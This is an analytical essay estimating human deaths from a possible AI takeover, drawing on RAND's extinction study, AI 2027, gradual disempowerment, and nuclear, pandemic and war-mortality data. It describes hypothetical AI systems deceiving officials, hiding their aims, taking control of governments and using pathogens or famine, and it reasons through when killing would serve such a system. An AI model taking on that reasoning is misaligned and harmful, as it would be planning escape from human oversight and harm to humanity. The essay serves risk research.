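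If an AI system has no use for human subjects, its takeover may be more like the spread of a new species than a coup. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects several such comparisons, including the fate of large animals after humans arrived. His estimates of the share of species that go extinct when a much more capable one appears range from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of about 7%. Combining all his comparisons, which also include governments, corporations and past inventions, he puts the average chance of human extinction by 2070 at between 0.03% and 4%, and the average chance that AI controls the resources humans now have at 16–26%. Control therefore looks several times more likely than extinction. But he calls the exercise rough, and it doesn't estimate how many people would die if some survived.

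### Dependence on human workers

An AI system that killed everyone today would soon stop running. A post on the AI Impacts blog makes this argument against Yudkowsky's image of all humans falling dead in the same second. Data centres need grid power and spare parts, and both the power plants and the factories that make the parts need human workers. The advanced chips that run AI systems last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers, who learned it through apprenticeship.

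Electricity is a tighter limit than chips. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half would still work three years after production stopped, which might give an AI system time to learn how to make more. But chips need electricity, and a grid without staff would fail long before then.

The AI Impacts post considers several ways around the problem. An AI system could work out how to do every job itself, but its survival would then depend on skills it had never tested. It could test them first, but people would notice it practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could force or persuade the right workers to cooperate, but it would have to control specialists in many countries. One commenter objected that the post overstates these difficulties because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's side. A system might,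 for instance, stockpile spare parts and run on a small fraction of today's chips.

An AI system that depends on human workers has a strong reason not to kill everyone at once, but a much weaker reason not to kill half of humanity, because it needs only certain workers and the people who feed, treat and supply them. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a war in which a robotics company releases a lethal pathogen after developing a vaccine for its own staff. Humans control the company in this story, but an AI system could protect its essential workers in the same way. The story also shows how a threat can go wrong, since the company hopes to bargain with the vaccine, but the negotiations fail and most people die within months.

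Robots would weaken the protection further. In that story, humanoid robots can do almost any human job by 2027, and by 2029 robot fleets mine and manufacture enough to build more robots without human help. Those dates are fictional, and at the end of 2026 people still run the mines, power stations and chip factories that AI systems rely on. AI Impacts points out that good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands but can't make a microchip. The important change comes when machines can maintain and reproduce the whole production chain, including the power supply.

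Robots make an AI system less dependent on people, but they also make it stronger, so people are less of a threat to it. The most dangerous period is therefore one in which the system no longer needs people but people can still defeat it. The reader who proposed the engineered virus expected an AI system to release it in this period, as soon as there were enough robots. If robots become capable long before people stop being a threat to AI systems, the period could last for years. If AI systems gain control of governments and armies first, it might never occur, and the takeover would not require killing at any stage.

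### Killing after control is secure

The race ending of *AI 2027* follows the second pattern. An American company finds signs that its best system is misaligned but keeps using it because it fears losing a race with China. The system's successors win the trust of officials and take over more and more government and military work. They use the arms race to justify building huge numbers of robots. Eventually the American and Chinese systems agree to divide the future between themselves. They release biological weapons only in 2030, when people have become an obstacle to further expansion.

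By then the killing makes almost no difference to the takeover. Greenblatt uses the scenario to illustrate why an AI system might hold back from mass killing, because doing it at any earlier stage would only have added risk, while the system could go on accumulating power without it. The sequence is coherent, but one scenario can't show that a real takeover would go this way.

Nearly all the deaths in this scenario come after the AI systems gain effective control. In Greenblatt's scheme, they count mainly as deaths from industrial expansion rather than from the takeover itself, even though the AI systems use weapons.

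### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system plotting against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve human interests largely because they need people to function. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumers, who get most of their money from work, account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would largely disappear, governments would rely on taxes on AI profits, and machines could replace the soldiers. Companies and countries that tried to keep people in charge would lose out to competitors that didn't.

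This process need not kill anyone. In the milder version, relative disempowerment, people keep a good income from investments or state payments but lose nearly all their influence. Death rates might even fall if AI improved medicine. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making things that only humans buy. The main cause of death would then be hunger or the loss of other necessities, rather than a plague as in *AI 2027*. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford what they need to survive.

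In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, this path ends with most people dead, though nobody sets out to exterminate humanity. Robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber human workers, consumers and voters. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, so they cover the farmland. Machines kill the people who protest violently, and most other people starve within a few years after the world gives up agriculture.

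The weakest step is the one from relative to absolute disempowerment. An economy many times larger than today's could feed eight billion people with a small part of its output, so people would starve only if something prevented this. Kulveit and colleagues answer that state payments would make people dependent on governments that no longer needed them. They compare these governments to states that live off oil, which can be less responsive to their citizens. But many oil states feed their citizens well, so a government's independence from taxpayers doesn't by itself lead to famine. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, however, and nobody has seen how a state behaves when it needs neither.

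The process might also stop before it is complete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that technology keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could instead cause political upheaval that halts the building of AI systems and perhaps kills many people. Greenblatt's 50% covers little of this, because his definition of takeover excludes power that AI systems acquire through deals they largely keep. Someone who expects gradual disempowerment to end in famine would have to count those deaths separately.

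## How many people could weapons kill directly?

Nuclear bombs are the only existing weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people within days. In one model of a very large nuclear war, the bombs themselves kill about 5% of humanity. An engineered pandemic could in principle kill several times as many. Killing everyone is much harder, because the people who survive each attack are the ones who were hardest to reach.

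### Nuclear war

The world's nuclear arsenals look large enough to kill everyone. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 killed more than 200,000 people within a short time, according to *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment*. At the start of 2026, nine countries had 12,187 warheads, of which 9,745 were available for military use. *Um mundo armado para o próprio fim?* (Estado de Minas, 2026), a Brazilian newspaper report on an annual survey of these arsenals, estimates their combined power at about 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. It also says that about 140,000 people died at Hiroshima. Multiplying the number of bombs by the deaths at Hiroshima gives almost 19 billion deaths, more than twice the number of people alive.

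The multiplication fails because the world doesn't have 135,000 intact cities as crowded as Hiroshima. Bombs that fall on ruins kill few more people, and a bomb with ten times the explosive power destroys much less than ten times the area. Models that assign the bombs to actual targets give much lower death tolls.

Princeton's Science and Global Security (2022), a research programme on nuclear arms, describes a simulated war between NATO and Russia that kills 34.1 million people and injures 57.4 million. Most of the casualties come in a 45-minute phase in which each side attacks the other's 30 largest cities and economic centres, hitting each with five to ten warheads. The deaths are 0.4% of the world's population, or 1.1% if all the injured die too. Fallout and other long-term effects would add significantly to the total. Alexander Glaser, who co-directs the programme, told Princeton Alumni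 Weekly that the simulation was not a forecast or the most likely outcome of a war. It isn't an upper limit either, since the attacks on cities use at most 600 warheads.

In 2022, researchers modelled the climate effects of six nuclear wars, starting from higher estimates of direct deaths. Their smallest war, in which India and Pakistan use 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons, kills 27 million people directly. The largest involves 4,400 bigger weapons and attacks on seven countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and kills 360 million. Two other wars between India and Pakistan differ only in the number of weapons. Using 250 weapons kills 127 million people directly, and using 500 kills only 37 million more, presumably because the first weapons hit the most crowded places.

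In the largest war, each weapon kills about 82,000 people on average. If all 9,745 available warheads did the same, they would kill about 800 million people, or a tenth of humanity. That is probably too high for a war between the same countries, which would run out of large cities to attack. It might be too low for an AI system that wanted to kill as many people as possible, which would have no reason to spare neutral countries. Greenblatt guesses that a large exchange would directly kill fewer than a billion people, which is consistent with this rough estimate. Famine after the war might indirectly kill far more.

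### The worst plagues and massacres

Past wars and pandemics have killed small shares of the world's population but very large shares of particular groups. In the table below, the figures for influenza and the epidemics in the Americas come from *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of what could kill everyone. *Environmental Health* gives the estimate for the Thirty Years' War and death tolls of around 10 million for the First World War and over 50 million for the Second. The percentages for the world wars are based on assumed world populations of about 1.8 and 2.3 billion. The other rows give commonly cited historical estimates.

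| Event | Population affected | Share that died |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | The world | About 0.6% |
| Second World War | The world | Over 2% |
| Influenza pandemic of 1918 | The world | 1–5% |
| Khmer Rouge rule, 1975–79 | Cambodia | About a fifth to a quarter |
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–48 | Parts of Germany and Eastern Europe | A third or more |
| Black Death, 14th century | Europe | About a third to a half |
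| The Holocaust | Europe's Jews | About two thirds |
| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | Rwanda's Tutsi | About three quarters |
| Epidemics after European contact | Indigenous peoples of the Americas | About 90% |

Hunger and lack of medical care killed many of the Cambodians counted in the table and made several of the other disasters worse. The table therefore overstates how many people violence or infection can kill without social collapse.

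Even so, the genocides show that killers don't need advanced weapons to destroy most of a group if they control the territory and have enough people willing to kill. In Rwanda, the killing took about a hundred days, and many of the killers used machetes. An AI system with a large robot army might not need willing people. But in both genocides, a quarter to a third of the intended victims survived, even though the killers had the power of a state. Some hid or fled, and others lived because an opposing army defeated the killers before they finished.

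Disease has killed larger shares of populations than war. RAND, an American research organisation, has warned that severe future biological attacks may approach the scale of the Black Death or the epidemics in Mesoamerica. If a pandemic killed a third to a half of the world's population today, 2.7 to 4.1 billion people would die, several times the ceiling for nuclear weapons. At the 90% rate of the American epidemics, 7.4 billion would die and about 820 million would survive. But that rate may be a poor guide to a single attack, because many diseases caused those deaths over several generations, among people with little immunity.

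Killing more than about a billion people directly would therefore almost certainly require a pathogen, until someone invents a new kind of weapon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that very rapid technological progress could produce such weapons, and that a single release could kill most people on Earth unless countries had prepared thoroughly, such as by stockpiling protective suits.

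### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed to them too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. The collapse of society or the death of most people did not count as extinction.

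**Nuclear war.** The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched every warhead, some people would survive, because the bombs could not target everybody directly or irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The researchers also considered three ways an AI could start a nuclear war: a government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might gain unauthorised control. They treated the last two as serious risks.

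**Pathogens.** The team could neither show that a pandemic was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. Vermeer writes that lethality close to 100% is probably achievable. The main obstacle to extinction is that communities would isolate themselves once they realised that a pandemic threatened the species, so an AI would have to find and kill them separately.

**Geoengineering.** The researchers concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of the hypothesis, according to The Sociable's *RAND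 wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length. Anyone attempting it would have to run a huge chemical industry and hide its purpose from international monitors. The researchers also found it unclear what AI would contribute.

The results are less reassuring than the summary that extinction would be "very hard". Of the three cases, only nuclear war clearly fits the hypothesis. Human extinction by geoengineering is physically possible, and the pandemic case remains open. What makes both difficult is the number of things an AI would have to be able to do, and the researchers identified four requirements:

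- It would need the objective of causing extinction.
- It would need control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch missiles.
- It would need to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would need to keep running without human maintainers, because it would have to go on killing after society collapsed.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but Vermeer thinks developers might plausibly create a system with all of them, perhaps without intending to. AI companies are building more autonomous systems, and researchers have already observed that AI can scheme and deceive.

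The last requirement would currently be the hardest for an AI system to meet, because AI systems still depend on human workers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the arguments of optimists and pessimists about AI risk, includes the claim that superintelligence will arrive before AI systems can sustain themselves. On this view, if civilisation collapsed, the AI would stop working and some humans would survive. Even if that is right, an AI system that miscalculated could kill seven billion people before it stopped working.

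The requirement that an AI want extinction applies only to the three cases, which the team found could not plausibly cause extinction by accident. The team did not study an AI industry that makes the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product, which is the largest source of extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate.

### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave 820,000 alive. Vermeer thinks that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a weapon would have to kill about 99.99994% of people, or all but one in every 1.6 million. Going from 99.99% to 99.99994% would add fewer than a million deaths to a toll of more than eight billion, but most of those people would have survived because the weapon had failed to reach or kill them.

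Lethality alone doesn't determine the number of survivors, because a pathogen cannot kill the people it never infects. If a share *a* of the population catches a disease and a share *f* of those infected die, the survivors are

population × (1 − *a* × *f*).

If a disease infected everybody and killed 99.99% of them, 820,000 people would survive. If 1% of people escaped infection, about 83 million would survive, roughly a hundred times as many. Making the disease deadlier would then barely reduce the number of survivors, because even a fatality rate of 100% would leave 82 million people alive.

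People might escape infection because they live far from others or isolate themselves in time. New Zealand researchers who ranked 20 island nations as possible refuges put their own country second, since a closed, self-sufficient island could preserve a technically skilled population. New Zealand has more than five million people, so if it alone kept a pathogen out, survivors would number a thousand times the 5,000 in this example.

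Isolation works only if people have enough warning and can keep it up without imports. It would also be less reliable against an enemy that could send machines after them. The RAND team assumed that only widespread, generally capable robots or human helpers could hunt down isolated people, and some readers thought it had underestimated existing drones. But an AI system that relied on drones would have to find every remote settlement and keep the drones supplied while the world economy collapsed.

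Immunity also provides protection, since people's bodies respond differently to the same disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Engineered organisms, however, could evade immunity. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, a synthetic form of life that might bypass the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

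Experts disagree widely about how likely such events are. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one assessment that the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen is "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at as much as 1 in 30 over the coming century. A commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* took a position between the two in October 2026. *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026) reports the commission's finding that nuclear war and biological weapons made with AI could threaten humanity's survival by 2100, but that the likelihood was low.

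The survivors would still have to stay alive and have children. One researcher who studied recovery after a collapse guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not at a death rate of around 99.999%, which would leave about 80,000 people. That is far more than Vermeer's few thousand, because survivors might be scattered in small groups, suffer further disasters, or avoid one another for fear of infection until each group was too small to last. The RAND team also thought a reduced population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, a case for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, not just show that a disaster would be enormous.

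### An AI with unlimited time

A month after RAND published its study, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that the researchers had mostly tested the wrong event. RAND's researchers examined whether a nuclear war, a pandemic or a heated atmosphere could cause human extinction. The Observatory argued that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It added that a system much more intelligent than the researchers would not be limited to the three methods they studied.

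The Observatory's main example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the country to surrender. The figure leaves out the soldiers who had already died in the fighting, and the Dutch surrendered partly because they expected other cities to be bombed next. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Germany took control of the country with relatively few deaths, and that control made it possible for the occupiers to murder about three quarters of the country's Jews over the next few years, far more people than the bombing had killed.

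The same history shows that killing everyone is hard. The German occupiers had population registers, police and several years, yet a quarter of Dutch Jews survived, many because other people hid them. But survival rates in past genocides are weak evidence about a takeover that had already eliminated all resistance, because an AI system might have much better surveillance and nobody would be left to liberate the country.

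Some readers thought the objection unfair. One pointed out that losing control of the world would not make nuclear weapons any deadlier, and that RAND had deliberately limited its study to a few techniques. The team also considered sequences of attacks. It said that a capable adversary would probably combine several methods, and it included its fourth requirement because an AI would need to follow up. But the study says little about an AI that already governs the planet and can take its time.

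An AI system with imperfect weapons could eventually kill everyone if it kept finding and killing people faster than they could replace their losses. Dispersal and isolation would delay this but not prevent it. If 820,000 people survived a pandemic and nobody attacked them, births that increased their number by 2% a year would bring the population back to 8.2 billion in about 465 years. If machines instead found and killed 10% of them every year, fewer than 5,000 would remain after about 60 years, even with the same birth rate.

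A system that could hunt people for 60 years without serious opposition would have little to fear from them, though, so it would have little reason to kill them in self-defence. Killing the last survivors makes sense mainly if the AI wants people dead for some other reason, and Greenblatt gives only a 4% chance that an AI would kill everyone because of such a wish. RAND's findings make his separate 5% chance that the takeover itself causes extinction look somewhat high, unless the takeover includes decades of pursuit. The findings do much less to lower his estimate that a takeover would kill a quarter of humanity on average, since a pandemic could kill half the world without coming close to extinction.

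Moon, who co-wrote the study, has since modelled gradual disempowerment with his RAND colleague Benjamin Boudreaux. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their agency. If AI systems took control that way, people might have no warning that would lead them to isolate themselves, and any killing would begin after they had lost the means to resist.

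## How many indirect deaths have come with past wars, conquests and epidemics?

Weapons cause only some of the deaths in most wars. People also die because they flee into crowded camps, run out of food or can't reach a clinic. A widely quoted rule is that there are four of these indirect deaths for every direct one. If it held during an AI takeover, weapons that killed 5% of humanity would indirectly kill another 20%, and the total would match Greenblatt's estimate of a quarter. But the ratio in real wars has ranged from almost zero to more than fifteen, and the rule can't hold if weapons kill more than a fifth of humanity, because the total would exceed the number of people alive.

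### How researchers count indirect deaths

It is usually clear when a bullet has killed someone. When a child dies of malaria during a war, nobody can tell whether that child would have survived in peacetime. Researchers therefore estimate indirect deaths for a whole population, by subtraction:

indirect deaths = all deaths − deaths expected without the war − violent deaths

Death registers would be the best source for how many people died during a war, but they often stop working in one. Interviewers instead visit a random sample of households, ask who lived there on an earlier date, and record who has died since and how. Researchers calculate the deaths expected without the war from a baseline, the death rate before the war or in a comparable place at peace.

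A 2020 household survey in Ouaka, a conflict-ridden part of the Central African Republic, shows how much estimates of indirect deaths depend on the normal death rate assumed. *Mortality beyond emergency threshold in a silent crisis* gives a death rate of 1.33 per 10,000 people a day, with violence causing about 13% of the deaths. Non-violent deaths therefore outnumbered violent ones by more than six to one, but many of those people would have died even without the conflict. There were fewer than four indirect deaths for each violent one if the normal rate was 0.5, which other researchers have used for southern Sudan, and about two if it was 0.8.

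Surveys also miss households in which everyone died, because nobody is left to answer. This is a small problem in most wars, but it would be a serious one after a pandemic that wiped out whole families.

### The rule of four to one

The rule comes from the Geneva Declaration Secretariat, a body that studied armed violence. In *The Many Victims of War* (2008), it compared 13 conflicts, including these seven:

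| Conflict | Indirect deaths per direct death | War deaths per year, as a share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | About 0 | 0.3% |
| Darfur, 2003–05 | 2.3 | 0.7% |
| Iraq, 2003–07 | 3.0 | 0.2% |
| East Timor, 1974–99 | 4.6 | 0.6% |
| Angola, 1975–2002 | 8.1 | 0.7% |
| Democratic Republic of Congo, 1998–2002 | 9.0 | 1.3% |
| Sierra Leone, 1991–2002 | 15.7 | 1.1% |

The median of all 13 ratios is 4.8. The secretariat concluded that most recent wars with good data had between three and 15 indirect deaths per direct death, and it chose four as a cautious average. Incident reports recorded roughly 52,000 direct deaths a year, and multiplying by four gave at least 200,000 indirect deaths a year worldwide. The secretariat meant the rule to give an order of magnitude for the wars of 2004–07, most of which were in poor countries.

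Some of the high ratios may be partly due to undercounted violent deaths. Sierra Leone's ratio is based on an estimate of about 26,700 violent deaths, which the secretariat itself considered low. If the true number was twice that and the total of 462,000 is right, the ratio falls from about 16 to under 8. For southern Sudan between 1999 and 2005, researchers found records of only 1,381 violent deaths among about 427,000 excess deaths, or about 300 indirect deaths for each direct one. The secretariat's comparison gives this war a ratio of 9, apparently because it records only that more than 90% of the deaths were indirect. Even if the records missed nine out of ten violent deaths, the true ratio would be about 30.

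In 2023, Brown University's Costs of War project used the rule to estimate that at least 4.5 million people had died in the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001. It multiplied about 900,000 direct deaths in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen by four to get about 3.6 million indirect deaths. Because the calculation assumes that most deaths are indirect, the result can't be further evidence that wars kill mostly through hunger and disease, though people sometimes cite it as such.

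### Congo and the disputed baseline

The best-known measurement of indirect deaths comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, ran five surveys between 2000 and 2007. *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, by Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues, reports the last survey, which covered 14,000 households across all 11 provinces. The researchers found 2.2 deaths per 1,000 people a month, compared with an average of 1.4 for sub-Saharan Africa. They estimated that this difference amounted to 727,000 excess deaths over 16 months in a country of about 60 million people. Together with the earlier surveys, this brought their total since August 1998 to 5.4 million.

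Violence caused only 0.4% of the deaths in the last survey. More than half resulted from malaria and other fevers, diarrhoea, chest infections, tuberculosis and newborn conditions. Children under five were 19% of the population but 47% of the dead.

The *Human Security Report*, a Canadian review of trends in war, challenged the total on two grounds, which *Estimating War Deaths* (Spagat, Mack and colleagues, 2009) summarises. The report argued that the two earliest surveys were too flawed to use because their samples were not representative, as African Arguments' *Human Security Report: Debate on Mortality in Crisis* (2010) explains. It also argued that the baseline death rate for the other three surveys was too low. Using a higher rate reduced their estimate of 2.83 million excess deaths by more than two-thirds.

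A modest change in the baseline was enough to produce such a large cut. The Rescue Committee had used 1.5 deaths per 1,000 a month for most of the period, while its critics preferred 2.0, the rate in western Congo in 2000. With a measured rate of 2.2, raising the baseline from 1.4 to 2.0 removes three quarters of the excess deaths. Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010) sides with the Rescue Committee, whose baseline was already higher than the 1.3 from the 1984 census and UNICEF's 1.2 for 1996. The critics' baseline also comes from a year in which Congo was at war, so it may include some deaths caused by the war. But Congo's economy and health services had been decaying for decades, so an average for sub-Saharan Africa might understate how many Congolese would have died in peacetime.

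Les Roberts, in *Human Security Report: A Major Blow to Humanitarian Accountability*, accused the critics of contradicting their previous report, in which they had said that war-related diseases kill and disable far more people than bombs and bullets. Roberts had worked on the early surveys, so he was defending his own results. Rejecting those surveys leaves no estimate for the worst years of the war, but it doesn't show that few people died in the period the surveys covered.

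The dispute matters less for the ratio of indirect to violent deaths. The last survey implies about 90 indirect deaths for every violent one on the Rescue Committee's baseline, and about 20 on the critics' baseline. Both ratios are far above four, partly because the survey covered deaths from 2006 onwards, more than three years after the war formally ended, when killings had become rare but clinics and farms had not recovered.

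### Gaza

Michael Spagat, who co-wrote the summary of the Congo dispute, later led a survey in Gaza that found the opposite pattern. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 2,000 households around New Year 2025, about 15 months into the war. An adult in each household listed everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, and any children born since, and said what had happened to them.

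The researchers estimated that 75,200 people had died violently, or 3.4% of Gaza's population. Another 16,300 had died of other causes, but about 7,700 of those deaths would have been expected without the war. That left 8,540 excess non-violent deaths, or one for every nine violent deaths. The four-to-one rule would have predicted about 300,000, or 35 times as many.

The estimate is probably somewhat low. Interviewers couldn't reach the areas where about a fifth of the population remained, and aid was especially scarce in the north. The researchers also counted 12,200 missing people as alive. Even if the true number of indirect deaths were three times as high, violent deaths would still have outnumbered them by nearly three to one. Conditions worsened after the survey, with a famine declared in Gaza City in August 2025, and the researchers think the ratio of indirect to violent deaths has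 probably risen since.

A collapse of medical care can be catastrophic for people with a particular illness and still add little to the death toll of a whole population. This helps explain how the total could be so low in Gaza even though hospitals were failing. Earlier research found that about 40% of Gaza's dialysis patients had died or left the territory. If there were 1,000 to 2,000 such patients and 40% died, that would add only 400 to 800 deaths.

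Like Gaza, Yemen is an exception, though the Costs of War project applied the rule there. Spagat and colleagues point out that combat caused about two thirds of Yemen's excess deaths between 2015 and 2019, or about one indirect death for every two direct ones.

### What makes the ratio high or low

A high ratio of indirect to violent deaths can mean that many people died of hunger and disease, or that few died violently. The ratio was hundreds of times higher in Congo than in Gaza, mostly because a much smaller share of Congo's population died violently. In the last Congo survey, excess non-violent deaths were nearly 1% of the population a year on the Rescue Committee's baseline and about 0.24% on its critics' baseline, compared with about 0.3% a year in Gaza. Congo's indirect death rate was therefore somewhere between slightly lower than Gaza's and three times as high.

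Duration has a similar effect, because killing often peaks early while disease continues. *Beyond the Battlefield* (Alda and Mc Evoy, 2017) shows this in Darfur, using research that combined 107 surveys. In the first phase, up to March 2004, there were almost three violent deaths for every indirect one. During the rest of 2004 there were four or five indirect deaths for every violent one, and from mid-2006 there were at least ten. A prediction for the rest of the war based on the ratio in early 2004 would have missed most of the deaths.

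Poverty makes people more vulnerable to begin with. A well-fed, vaccinated population can survive months of disruption that would kill many malnourished children. Kosovo had a very low ratio of indirect to direct deaths, which the Geneva Declaration Secretariat attributes to fairly good health services before the war, a short period of fighting and relief that arrived quickly.

Displacement crowds people into places with dirty water and little food. Alda and Mc Evoy suggest that indirect deaths in Darfur depended more on recent displacement and the availability of aid than on the level of violence. But displacement doesn't always lead to mass death. More than 80% of Gaza's people had fled their homes at least once by the time of the survey.

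Outside aid can prevent many deaths through vaccines, food and clean water. In Congo's five most unstable provinces, the monthly death rate fell from 5.4 per 1,000 around 2000 to 2.6 in 2006–07. Those provinces received most of the country's peacekeepers and humanitarian aid, but the fighting had also eased, so aid can't explain the whole drop. For reasons like these, Alda and Mc Evoy want researchers to replace the single ratio with a range that depends on the place and the phase of the war. They wrote for the Small Arms Survey, which had hosted the Geneva Declaration Secretariat.

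### The conquest of the Americas

The European conquest of the Americas cut a whole population off from outside help, which none of these modern wars did. The invaders took control of the land, and no friendly power could send food or doctors. The Indigenous population fell by about 90% after contact, and disease killed far more people than the conquerors' weapons did.

Nobody counted the dead, so any ratio is a guess. If violence killed 5% of people and everything else killed 85%, there were 17 other deaths for every violent one. If violence killed 15% and everything else killed 75%, the ratio was five to one.

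It is also hard to say how many of the other deaths came from social collapse. Smallpox and measles would have killed many people with no immunity even in a peaceful and well-fed society, but conquest, forced labour and hunger made the epidemics worse. Nahua accounts of the smallpox epidemic of 1520 in Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, describe people starving because everyone around them was too ill to bring food. An engineered pathogen could likewise kill people today who would have recovered if someone had been well enough to look after them.

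### Ebola and the loss of ordinary care

The Ebola epidemic of 2014–15 in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone offers better data on how one disease can increase deaths from others. Clinics closed as staff died, and people who feared infection avoided those that stayed open. In some places, outpatient attendance fell to a tenth of its usual level.

Parpia, Ndeffo-Mbah and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Response to 2014–2015 Ebola Outbreak on Deaths from Malaria*, fitted computer models of malaria, HIV and tuberculosis to the number of deaths before the epidemic, then simulated cutting treatment by half. They estimated about 10,600 additional deaths from the three diseases, compared with just under 10,000 reported deaths from Ebola by early March 2015. Walker, White and colleagues (2015), in *Malaria morbidity and mortality in Ebola-affected countries caused by decreased health-care capacity*,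 modelled a complete halt to malaria care in 2014 and estimated 10,900 additional deaths from malaria alone, with a plausible range of 5,700 to 21,400.

These estimates assume that treatment fell by a given amount, and nobody knows exactly how far it fell. They also leave out women who died in childbirth and patients who needed surgery. Still, both models suggest that the loss of ordinary care killed people on a scale comparable to Ebola.

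The ratio varied widely between countries even within this epidemic. In the model by Parpia and colleagues, Guinea had almost three indirect deaths for every reported Ebola death, while Liberia had little more than one indirect death for every three reported Ebola deaths. This was partly because Guinea had fewer Ebola deaths and many more people with malaria.

Indirect deaths don't keep rising in proportion to direct ones. In the same model, cutting treatment by 90% raised the additional deaths in the three countries to about 20,000, or roughly 0.1% of the population. If Ebola had killed a hundred times as many people, deaths from untreated malaria, HIV and tuberculosis could not have risen a hundredfold, because most of the treatment was already gone. Only the failure of something everyone needs, such as food or clean water, could push the indirect toll much higher.

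### Why the ratio can't be multiplied up for a takeover

A fixed ratio has a ceiling. If weapons kill a share *D* of the population, there are only (1 − *D*) ÷ *D* people left for each person killed, so the ratio can't exceed that number. The rule of four to one therefore implies very different things at different scales:

| Share of people killed directly | Indirect deaths at four to one, as a share of the original population | Share of the remaining people who would have to die |
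|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 40% | 44% |
| 20% | 80% | 100% |

If more than a fifth of the population is killed directly, there cannot be four indirect deaths for each direct one, because fewer than four people would remain for each one killed. A pathogen that killed half of humanity, for example, could be followed by at most one indirect death for each direct one.

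The evidence for the rule comes from the wars at the top of the table. Even on the Rescue Committee's high estimates, violence killed about 0.1% of Congo's population a year between 1998 and 2002, and the war killed 1.3% a year from all causes. If people died at that higher rate worldwide, about 108 million would die each year, and it would take 19 years for deaths to equal a quarter of today's population. A takeover that killed a quarter of humanity within a few years would be far outside the range of the wars the rule is based on.

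It is more useful to estimate the share of people who would die among those whom weapons had spared. If that share is *h*, then

total share killed = *D* + (1 − *D*) × *h*

Suppose that weapons kill 1% of people. If 4% of the rest die indirectly, the total is about 5% and the ratio of indirect to direct deaths is about four. If half of the rest die indirectly, the total is just over 50% and the ratio is about 50. An AI system could also cut off electricity or food without using any weapons. *D* would then be zero, and a method that starts by counting people killed in violence would miss even an enormous indirect toll.

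Wars in poor countries might give too low a value of *h* for a takeover, because people in most of those wars had outside help. Aid agencies bought food and medicine in countries at peace, and many refugees could cross a border. If a takeover disrupted every country at once, no functioning outside world would be left to send relief, and an AI system that controlled ports and airspace could block any relief that remained. In the Thirty Years' War, which went on for decades without modern relief, hunger and plague killed most of the victims, and *h* reached about a third in some regions.

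But those wars might also give too high a value for *h*. Many of their victims were small children who died of infections that vaccines, clean water and cheap drugs prevent elsewhere. If an AI system took over governments quickly and left farms, power stations and hospitals running, *h* could be close to zero. With 8.2 billion people exposed, each percentage point of *h* would mean up to 82 million deaths. *h* depends mainly on how long people would have to live without power, water, medical care and food, and how many could survive that long.

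## How many would die if power, water and medical care failed?

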